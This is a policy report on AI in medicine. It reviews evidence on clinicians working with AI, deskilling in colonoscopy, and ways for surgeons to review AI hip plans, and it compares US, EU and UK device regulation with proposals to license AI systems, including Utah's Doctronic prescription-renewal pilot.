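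*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and argues that the discouraging average result reflects experiments that paid too little attention to human learning. A surgeon who sees how hundreds of plans turn out might learn when to distrust the software, which a volunteer in a short experiment cannot do. The experiments also mostly tested one arrangement, since in more than 95% of the systems the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance.

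A newer medical trial found a smaller penalty. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% if they answered before seeing the AI's opinion and then revised, and 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from the physicians who saw its opinion first.

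The trial used the same cases and scoring as the earlier GPT-4 trial, in which access to the model barely helped doctors, so the way the system presents its advice may matter a great deal. But it recruited different physicians, who had more experience with such tools. It also used only six cases, and the score for AI alone came from 30 responses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled trials of this kind in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that doctors with a model did not consistently do better than the model alone, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

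Emanuel's argument is therefore plausible for tasks where AI is clearly better than doctors and both work from the same written facts. Hip planning isn't yet one of those tasks. In Huo and colleagues' comparison, people planning in three dimensions chose the right implant size about as often as AI did. Removing the surgeon's on-screen review might do little harm if surgeons seldom use it well, but in theatre they have information the software lacked, such as how firmly the bone grips a trial implant.

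### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The best-known evidence on whether doctors lose skills they leave to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The system marks suspicious growths on the screen, and the centres switched it on or off by date. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations in the three months before AI arrived to 22.4% in 648 examinations in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage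 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was not randomised, so the fall may have had another cause. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. The reasons for referral also changed, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

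The results of the examinations with AI are also consistent with Osmani's objection. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Loss of skill alone should not have lowered the detection rate while the AI was helping, unless doctors relied on it so much that they searched less carefully even then. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of such over-reliance, and later described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

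A larger study has since found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
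|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish study's main estimate. The inexperienced group's figure is less reliable because three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Both studies tested fairly short exposure to AI, so they cannot show the effects of ten years of use or of surgeons training with AI from the start.

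Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that losing practice at a task is not always harmful, since doctors may use the attention they save for something better, but that it becomes dangerous if nobody keeps the skills needed when the AI fails or its output is misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Hip surgeons, for example, could each plan a few cases a month by hand.

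### Better ways to review

One proposal is for surgeons to commit to their own plan before they see the software's, so that the AI's answer doesn't shape theirs. The evidence for this is weak. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's opinion first, and they scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 clinical studies and found larger benefits when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians committed to an answer first, but they still gave up a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA disagreed and was wrong.

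Having surgeons commit to a plan before they see the AI's also keeps them in practice and leaves a record of each disagreement, so a hospital can later find out whether the surgeon or the software tends to be right. But planning every hip by hand would use up the time that AI saves. The surgeon's plan also has to stay hidden from the software, which may otherwise just repeat it. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them first, compared with 3% when it had not.

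Sending only uncertain cases to a person looks more promising, at least in theory. The report on the transplant symposium describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, for AI to read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians. The radiologists in his team's study gained most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made them perform worse.

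The earlier example shows why this could help. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of its 10,000 plans as uncertain, and these include 300 of the 400 wrong ones. The reviewer still catches half of the errors and spoils 3% of the good plans.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Wrong plans corrected | Good plans spoiled | Wrong plans after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Review of all 10,000 plans | 200 | 288 | 488 |
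| Review of the 1,000 uncertain plans | 150 | 21 | 271 |

The reviewer now sees far fewer good plans that they might mistakenly change, and has ten times as long for each case. But 100 wrong plans go through without an on-screen check, and the benefit depends entirely on the software identifying which plans are likely to be wrong. If it picked the 1,000 plans at random, review would leave about 409 wrong plans, slightly more than with no review.

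Other AI systems can also provide a warning signal. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) randomised 72 physicians trained to use AI, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, with errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw both, the trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. A green light on a wrong plan might also do the same harm as a convincing citation, and this could happen often if the models share errors.

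Whichever design a hospital chooses, it can measure whether review works by mixing in test plans with known faults and removing them before anyone operates. If a surgeon caught the faults in ten of twenty test plans, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so the hospital would need to pool results over many months or several surgeons. It would also need to find out how often surgeons make good plans worse, for example by asking a colleague to compare the original and altered versions without knowing which is which.

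## Approval of AI tools as medical devices

A developer usually needs legal permission to sell surgical planning software before a hospital can obtain it and test how well its surgeons review AI plans. That permission covers only the task the developer has named, whereas a surgeon's licence covers a broad field of work. A hip surgeon, for example, needs no new permission to treat an unusual deformity. A regulator that clears the software has not assessed the skill of the surgeons who will use it.

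The intended use also affects what evidence the regulator requires. The FDA cleared AIJOINT to assist surgeons, so the evidence had to support a tool whose output a surgeon would check. The developer would have to go back to the FDA before selling the unchanged program as a substitute for the surgeon's judgement.

### How hip-planning software reaches the US market

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress narrowed this definition in the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded software for hospital administration, patient records and healthy living. The Act also excluded some decision-support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about a patient, if the professionals can independently review the basis for the recommendations.

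Software that plans a hip replacement from a CT scan can't use this exemption, because the Act excludes programs that analyse medical images. A program might qualify if it read only the patient's notes and advised the surgeon to consider cementing the stem because the patient's bones were weak. The FDA might therefore review only the first program, even though both would influence the same operation.

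In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on the exemption. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two of the guidance's criteria: whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgement, and whether the professional can check the reasoning. Commentators disagree about how much has changed. According to Eurofins' *Regulatory must reads*, the update significantly narrows what the FDA regulates, and the agency will not enforce device rules against certain functions that give a single "clinically appropriate" recommendation. Mondaq's *The State Of AI Regulation In Healthcare* takes the guidance to mean that products that directly influence clinical judgement will probably still need FDA review.

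The Congressional Research Service calls the update somewhat deregulatory, which is closer to the first reading. The difference matters a great deal to the developer of a program that recommends drugs from a patient's notes, but much less to the developer of a hip planner, because the rule about images is in the statute.

Once software counts as a device, its risk class largely determines what the developer must do. Class I is low risk, Class II moderate and Class III high. Developers in every class must register, report adverse events and run a quality system. Most Class II devices also need 510(k) clearance, and Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence from the developer. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead go through a de novo request. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them through 510(k).

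To get 510(k) clearance, a developer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale in intended use, technology and test performance. For example, the developer of a new hip planner could point to an older program in which a technician outlined the bones by hand, and show that the new one outlines them about as accurately and measures the same angles.

The developer does not have to show that patients walk better or need fewer repeat operations. The older program used for comparison may itself have reached the market by resembling a still older one, so a whole line of products can be sold without anyone having measured their effect on patients. This helps explain why the evidence on hip planning is mostly about implant sizes. But requiring a trial like RACER-Knee for every planner would take years and keep some useful products off the market, and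 a surgeon can usually correct a wrong size during the operation. Similarity to an older program is a reasonable test for software that drafts a plan for a surgeon to review, but a poor one for software that makes the final decision.

Software that finalised plans without a surgeon's review would probably have no equivalent on the market. Its developer would need to file a de novo request, the route IDx-DR took in 2018, or seek premarket approval if the FDA judged the risk to be high.

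The same rules are designed for devices that change little after review, so they suit metal implants better than neural networks. Developers generally have to make a new submission for significant changes. Since 2022, US law has let them agree some changes with the regulator in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes what the developer will modify and how it will assess the result.

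For example, the developer of a hip planner might expect to retrain its bone-outlining network every year on more scans that contain metal. Its plan could require each new version to outline a fixed set of test scans at least as accurately as the old one. It could also require separate results for hips with old implants, because average accuracy over all the scans could improve while accuracy on these rare hips got worse. If a version passed, the developer could release it without another submission to the FDA. The plan would not cover a version that also advised whether to operate, because the FDA would never have considered that function.

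### The FDA's two axes of risk

Generative AI fits these rules less well. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's definition of generative AI, which covers models that imitate their input data to produce new text, images or other content. A chatbot that advises people with hip pain on whether to have surgery meets that definition, but it is not clear that a program that labels bone on a scan and fits an implant to it does.

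Whether the FDA has authorised any generative device depends on how "generative" is defined. The Congressional Research Service found no sign of one by June 2026, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a narrow language model function that works under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics says UpDoc has a conversational interface but follows a fixed protocol, so it may be fair either to count it as generative or not to.

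On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper has no legal force and is not even draft guidance. The FDA left open whether it already has the power to do what the paper discusses.

The paper places each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the device acts. At the lowest level, it gives information without directing an action, such as a risk score for heart disease. At the next level, it directs an action, such as telling a patient to go to hospital. Above that, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts with no supervision. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reproduces the FDA's examples, which show that a higher position on either axis can raise the risk.

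| What the device does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts without supervision | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A chatbot for hip patients could fall in several places on this grid. If it reports how much pain relief patients usually get from surgery, it only informs. If it tells a particular patient to have the operation, it directs an action, and a wrong answer could mean an unnecessary operation or years of avoidable pain. Because a chatbot may shift from informing to directing within a single conversation, the FDA is considering how to assess whole conversations as they would realistically develop. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating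 GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* adds that the agency is asking whether a "talk to your doctor" line makes such advice less directive. That seems unlikely if the patient cannot get an appointment for six months.

The FDA lists further factors that can raise the risk, such as the user's expertise. A patient may be less able than a doctor to recognise a wrong answer, and a generalist less able than a specialist. The law firm WSGR notes that even a bare measurement can carry significant risk if the user cannot check it. Although the paper is about generative AI, the same problem can arise when a hip planner misplaces a landmark but still shows a precise angle.

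The grid does not include how often a device is wrong. Two chatbots that give the same kind of advice would fall in the same place on it even if one erred ten times as often. The expected-harm test requires both error rate and severity, so regulators can use the grid to decide how much evidence to demand, but not whether the device is good enough.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has also not explained how the grid relates to Classes I to III, how much testing each part of the grid calls for, or which generative products count as devices. A developer can therefore estimate its chatbot's risk and still not know what to submit.

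### Testing a device as if it were a clinician

Developers can test ordinary software by checking its outputs on a representative set of inputs. This is harder for a chatbot because people can type anything into it, and the same question may get different answers on different days. The FDA therefore accepts that testing "every conceivable input" may be unreasonable, according to Digital Health Insights. Medical schools can't test students on everything either, so they examine a sample of knowledge and skills, then supervise the students with real patients. The FDA proposes a similar approach, starting with standard tests that it calls benchmarking.

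| Area | What the tests would cover | How a hip chatbot could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within its task, admitting uncertainty | Treats a fever and a hot, painful new joint as normal soreness |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Recommends surgery without asking what the patient can still do |
| Generalisability | Stable answers across wordings, repeated runs and groups of patients | Gives different advice when the patient writes in dialect |
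| Acting through other tools, if it does so | Planning, noticing tool errors, stopping for human approval | Books an operation after misreading the calendar |

The hip examples are hypothetical. The FDA's scheme can also count excessive caution as a failure. A chatbot harms people if it sends everyone to the emergency department or refuses ordinary questions.

Developers would have to test the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and screen design, because a high score for the underlying model is weak evidence of how well a product built on it works. The people who grade the answers should be independent of the company. Innolitics quotes the FDA as expecting the same when the grader is a language model, although such a grader may share the device's errors.

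After benchmarking, the developer would confirm that the device works in realistic use. The FDA describes five ways to do this, which expose patients to increasing risk. For the hip chatbot they might look like this:

1. The developer runs it on the stored records of past patients.
2. It runs alongside a real clinic, but nobody who treats the patients sees its answers. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.
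3. Trained actors describe hip problems to it.
4. Clinicians judge its answers in real cases.
5. Patients use it in a prospective study, which may be randomised.

Not every device would need the last step, and the FDA wants developers to choose according to the risk. Testing this chatbot on stored records would be a bad choice, because it would not measure how much accuracy the chatbot loses when patients describe their own symptoms. Testing it with actors would reveal some of that loss. But only a study that follows patients could show whether the chatbot recommends too many operations, because surgeons who graded its answers might also favor operating too often.

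The FDA also asks what the device should be compared with. WSGR lists several possibilities, including a panel of clinicians, typical clinicians in practice, and whatever would happen without the device, such as a long wait for a specialist or no treatment. The choice can decide the result, so a hospital with six hip specialists should not rely on a chatbot's approval if the chatbot was compared with no treatment. The intended use would have to name the patients for whom the comparison holds.

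The FDA suggests testing the clinician and the AI together for some devices. Extending this approach to hip-planning software would be a real change, since the usual studies do not measure how many bad plans the surgeon catches.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The most disputed idea in the paper is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if a developer monitors its device more closely once it is on sale. The developer could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after every change, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for declines in performance.

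Innolitics, which has lobbied for this exchange since 2024, argues that a study before launch tests one version of a product in one group of patients. The study costs money before the company has earned any, and this bankrupts some companies. Monitoring covers the version patients are using and finds failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to these companies, but its point about versions is sound. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has noted that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in use.

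Relying on case review after a device is in use exposes its first patients to errors that have not yet been found. Suppose clinicians review a random 2% of cases and recognise every error they see. Each serious error has a 1 in 50 chance of being in the sample, so an average of 50 will have occurred by the time the reviewers find the first. This average is the same whatever the error rate is. A lower rate only means that the 50 errors take longer to accumulate.

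Shadow deployment avoids much of this harm, since it shows how the device handles real cases while patients still get their usual care. Requiring a long period of shadow deployment before launch would address Innolitics' complaint about artificial test conditions, but not the complaint about cost. It also cannot show how patients or doctors respond to the device's advice, because they don't see that advice during the trial. Monitoring after launch is necessary to learn this, however good the earlier studies were.

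Developers may also lack control over the model they are monitoring, because many generative devices depend on a model from another company, which can update it without asking. The FDA asks how developers would detect such a change, and proposes a voluntary file in which that company could give the agency confidential information about the model's training and updates. Innolitics notes that the FDA itself sees "limited incentive to disclose". Hospitals would benefit more from a rule requiring device makers to secure advance notice of updates by contract than from a voluntary file.

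The discussion paper includes separate questions about agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps with little human review. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights the FDA's concern about an agent that controls another medical device. An example would be an agent that wrote a surgical plan and sent it to a bone-milling robot.

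### Competing advice and the PATIENT AI Act

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, and RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes their advice as widely varied. Stakeholders also disagree about whether device law suits AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, some want new powers for the FDA, particularly to monitor devices after sale, while others think its existing powers are flexible enough. A third group would treat generative AI more like a health care provider than a device, which leads towards licensing.

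On 29 October 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate health committee, released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act. ExecutiveGov reports that it would specify which AI products the FDA oversees and which fall to the federal office for health information technology (ONC). The committee expects this to focus scrutiny on higher-risk tools and make lower-risk ones easier to obtain. The draft would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis and would create a way to pay for AI-based tools.

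Rolling review could help when a developer discovers an unexpected fault, such as in how its software handles old implants, and wants to correct it quickly. A change control plan cannot cover that correction because it includes only changes the developer foresaw. The payment provision needs more caution because it would give hospitals a financial reason to adopt tools, and for most hip planners there is still no good evidence that patients benefit.

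CAP's *FDA modernization proposals target AI digital tools* summarises an earlier report in which Cassidy urged the FDA to respect the limits Congress had set on its power over decision-support software. If the final Act followed that recommendation, more programs that advise doctors without reading images could escape review. Stand for Health Freedom, which campaigns for patients, also criticised the draft in *The PATIENT AI Act Needs a Patient Rights Framework*. It asked for a right to know when AI materially influences a diagnosis or treatment, and a right to refuse autonomous AI care without losing insurance cover. The committee took comments until 1 December, and the draft has no legal effect.

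US developers therefore still work under the older rules, and may for some time. Covington compares the new paper with the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI, which introduced change control plans. Congress authorised those plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025.

### Two laws for one product in the European Union

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 governs whether a developer can sell software for planning hip surgery. For all but the lowest-risk software, the developer needs a certificate from a notified body rather than approval from a central agency like the US FDA. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices.

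Rule 11 of the Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in Class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Placing a hip implant's cup badly can lead to a repeat operation, so IIb seems right for software that plans hip replacements, although a developer might argue that the surgeon's check makes such an error unlikely.

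The AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. A hip planner in Class IIa or above would therefore be high-risk. The developer does not need two separate approvals, because the notified body can check the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, and one set of technical documents can serve both laws.

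The AI Act mostly adds requirements on data, records and human oversight. Developers must manage the quality of their training data and build in automatic logging. Article 14 requires them to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

Article 26 puts duties on the organisation that uses the system, which would usually be the hospital. It must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears to present a risk, the organisation must suspend its use and tell the developer.

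These duties cover much of what a reviewing surgeon needs, and they place part of the responsibility on the hospital, which United States device law mostly does not regulate. They do not specify how much time a surgeon should have to review each plan. Being aware of automation bias is not a strong protection either, since planted errors misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI.

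The EU AI Act requires that people be told when a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them, but only for a separate list of uses. That list includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general, so the requirement would not cover a patient whose hip surgery was planned by AI.

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for high-risk systems. The first applies to the separate list of uses, and the second to AI in products such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation therefore protects an EU hospital that buys a hip planner in December 2026, but the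 hospital's own duties under Article 26 start more than a year and a half later.

These rules may change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most high-risk duties do not apply directly. Supporters want to spare developers overlapping requirements. The two laws do overlap on risk management and technical documents, but much less on hospitals' duties, because the Medical Device Regulation mainly regulates the companies that make and sell devices.

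### Learner plates for AI in the United Kingdom

The UK regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on the country's future rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its main criticism is that current rules suit products which are "more static and easier to reliably assess at a single point in time" (quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*).

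The Commission also found that developers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, the lowest class, so regulators know little about the products' risks and benefits. It wants clearer definitions and classes, and requirements beyond self-registration for some of these products. In its earlier research, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance standards.

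The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's best-known proposal, staged authorisation, to learner drivers' L-plates. A new model would first work under close supervision and tight limits in hospitals that had shown they were ready, and its developer would gain fuller authorisation by demonstrating safety there. The FDA's idea similarly accepts more uncertainty at the start, but under staged authorisation clinicians could check every case beforehand instead of a sample afterwards.

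The value of the first stage depends on how many cases it includes, since a hundred cases without an error would rule out only fairly common errors. The stages would be more informative if the MHRA set in advance how many cases each one needs.

The Commission wants monitoring to continue for as long as a device is in use, and the public to be able to search for safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. It also recommends financial penalties for manufacturers that break the rules, and ways to approve changes to devices in advance. If the public information included how many patients each device had been used on, it would supply the figure missing from the reports on TruDi.

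Under the recommendations, developers and health care providers would share responsibility, and their contracts would set out which risks each side controls, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal claims, welcomed this but regretted the lack of specific proposals on product liability law. The government has not yet responded to the recommendations, and none of them is in force. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the staff and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

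### What device approval leaves uncovered

Device regulators never review many of the AI tools used in health care. In Federal News Network's *A lot of health AI isn’t where you think it is* (2026), Maya Sandalow of the Bipartisan Policy Center distinguishes clinical AI from administrative AI, which includes software that records consultations or helps insurers decide what to pay for. Different agencies may oversee the same program depending on where it is used. In the UK, the MHRA has confirmed that products which only transcribe or summarise consultations for a clinician to check are not medical devices. A summary that omits a patient's earlier hip infection could still mislead a surgeon planning the next operation.

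General chatbots are a larger gap. A company that offers its model for writing and conversation has not stated a medical purpose, even if thousands of people ask the model whether to have a hip replaced. A smaller company that uses the same model to build a careful adviser on hip replacement may face full device review. This is understandable, since regulators could hardly approve a general model for everything people might ask it, but more people may end up using the less tested product.

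Clearance of a hip planner does not establish that it works on a particular hospital's patients and scanner, or that it improves patients' lives. It also does not decide who pays if the plan injures someone. In the United States, doctors can generally use a legally sold device in ways its developer did not intend, so a surgeon may run a planner on a type of hip that the FDA never considered.

The FDA cleared AIJOINT on the assumption that a surgeon would competently review each plan, but device regulators have little means to enforce that review. Neither the FDA nor the developer is present when a surgeon approves a plan in ten seconds. States have begun to regulate the decision itself. Mondaq reports that by the end of 2025, 21 states had passed 33 laws on AI in health care, several of which require a licensed clinician to have the final say over diagnosis or treatment. Such laws would bar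 a hospital from letting hip-planning software decide alone, but a surgeon who approved every plan without reading it could appear to comply.

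## Licensing AI systems to practise medicine

If a state gives licensed clinicians the final say over treatment, software cannot legally make those decisions alone unless the state licenses it too. AP reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license such software. Utah has instead agreed not to enforce its licensing laws against a few companies. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania who favours licensing AI, told AP that Utah had given something non-human a medical licence, "whether or not we want to call it that".

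### What a licence does

A medical licence, unlike device approval, applies to a practitioner, and the authority that grants it can later question how the holder practises.

In the United States, doctors must earn an accredited degree, pass national examinations and treat patients under supervision before they can practise independently. Their licence is broad in scope, while those of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who may need an agreement with a supervising doctor, are narrower. Doctors must also continue their education. If a patient complains, a state medical board can investigate the doctor and impose a fine, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the licence. Hospitals also decide which procedures each surgeon may perform there, through a process called credentialing.

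If one surgeon's hip replacements kept dislocating, the hospital could stop that surgeon from performing the operation, and the medical board could examine individual cases. If a planning program kept producing bad plans, the FDA would collect reports and the developer might recall it, but the FDA does not decide whether a particular patient received adequate care.

Holland & Knight reports that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint over an AI chatbot in May 2026, the first action of its kind.

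### Two proposals and a working arrangement

Bressman and three co-authors argue for licensing in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2025. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute, they argue that device approval works best for a narrow tool from a single manufacturer. A generative product may combine one company's model, another's fine-tuning and a third's add-ons, so it can be unclear which company a regulator should hold accountable. Ideally, they would create a federal digital licensing board. The FDA would still assess products before sale, sparing developers 50 separate state applications, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

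The second proposal is *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a think tank. The institute starts from the premise that people will use medical AI whatever the law says, and that long waits and a shortage of doctors already harm patients. Its bill would create a new kind of licensed healthcare provider. The table compares both proposals with Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which is already in use.

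| Clause | Bressman and colleagues | Cicero Institute | Utah and Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the permission | The AI system | The company that operates it | The company |
| Test of competence | National examinations for each function | Benchmarks at least as high as a reasonably prudent clinician's performance | The state reviews a safety plan |
| Supervised start | Pilot at accredited centres | Provisional licence, normally for two years | Physicians review cases in three stages |
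| Scope | Named functions, patients and degree of autonomy | A class and an autonomy level | Renewals of about 190 listed drugs |
| Renewal | Updated tests every year | Annual performance reports | 12 months, with one possible extension |
| Discipline | Probation, required fixes, suspension or revocation, with a public database | Fines, probation, suspension or revocation | The state can end the agreement at any time |

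The Cicero bill has three licence classes. Class A is for services that a state regulates as medical practice and that do not rely on FDA clearance, Class B is for those with FDA clearance, and Class C is for therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis. Each licence also has an autonomy level. L1 covers advice on critical or urgent conditions, L2 covers acting under a clinician's supervision, and L3 covers acting alone. L0 is for exempt systems whose operators want a licence anyway, for example to bill for the service.

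Under these rules, AIJOINT would need no licence, because it advises a surgeon who remains responsible for the decision. Software that finalised hip plans by itself would need L3. Advisory software would stay exempt even if the surgeon approved every plan without reading it, a gap the bill shares with the state laws that require a human decision.

The bill makes it much easier to license AI than to restrict it. Any general rule that materially narrows what licensed AI may do needs six votes on a nine-member advisory board, so any four members can block it. Only four members have to be clinicians. The official in charge must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. The institute's stated aim is to stop doctors from using safety rules to protect their incomes, which is a real danger in licensing. But a fault that harms one patient in 5,000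 may take many thousands of cases to show up, and the evidence for a restriction may not exist until then.

Two other clauses weaken the supervised start. If the state misses its deadline of about three months, the applicant automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days, as long as it swears it has met the insurance, safety and reporting requirements. The state may also limit a new system to certain places or a set number of patients, but consenting patients whom a physician certifies as "high-need" are exempt from those limits. That group includes people with severe long-term illnesses, so some of the first patients to use an unproven system could be among those most at risk from its mistakes. They may also benefit most from it, but limits that exempt them would do little to reduce early harm.

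Bressman and colleagues' plan is a better way than the Cicero bill to find out whether a system works before patients depend on it. But the plan needs a federal board that does not exist, whereas a state could pass the bill next year.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Doctronic's prescription renewal service opened in Utah in January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the service costs $4 and covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the detailed terms. The parties signed this agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

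To renew a prescription through Doctronic, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of what pharmacies have dispensed, and the patient answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The software can then renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must refer complicated cases to a doctor.

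The state waived its ban on unlicensed practice for these renewals. It also promised not to discipline the company's clinicians merely because their names appear on prescriptions the AI renewed. Patients keep their legal remedies if the service harms them. However, the agreement exempts the AI from the telehealth rule that requires keeping a medical record for each patient and making it available, and a patient might need that record to complain.

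Under the agreement, physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after the pharmacy receives it, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic describes a stricter version, in which the 250-patient and 1,000-patient stages apply separately to each group of medicines. That may explain why doctors were still authorising every renewal in August.

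The agreement does not include an independent test of competence. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI and the clinician chose the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatments in 99.2%. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. More importantly, it tested the wrong task, because diagnosing a new complaint is quite different from noticing that a drug someone has taken for years no longer suits them.

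The state's medical board found out about the agreement only after the service had launched. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgement, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians also objected to renewals that no physician reviews at the time. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), the chair, Alan Smith, feared nothing would change "until we have some deaths", and several board members regarded the pilot as unlicensed medical practice.

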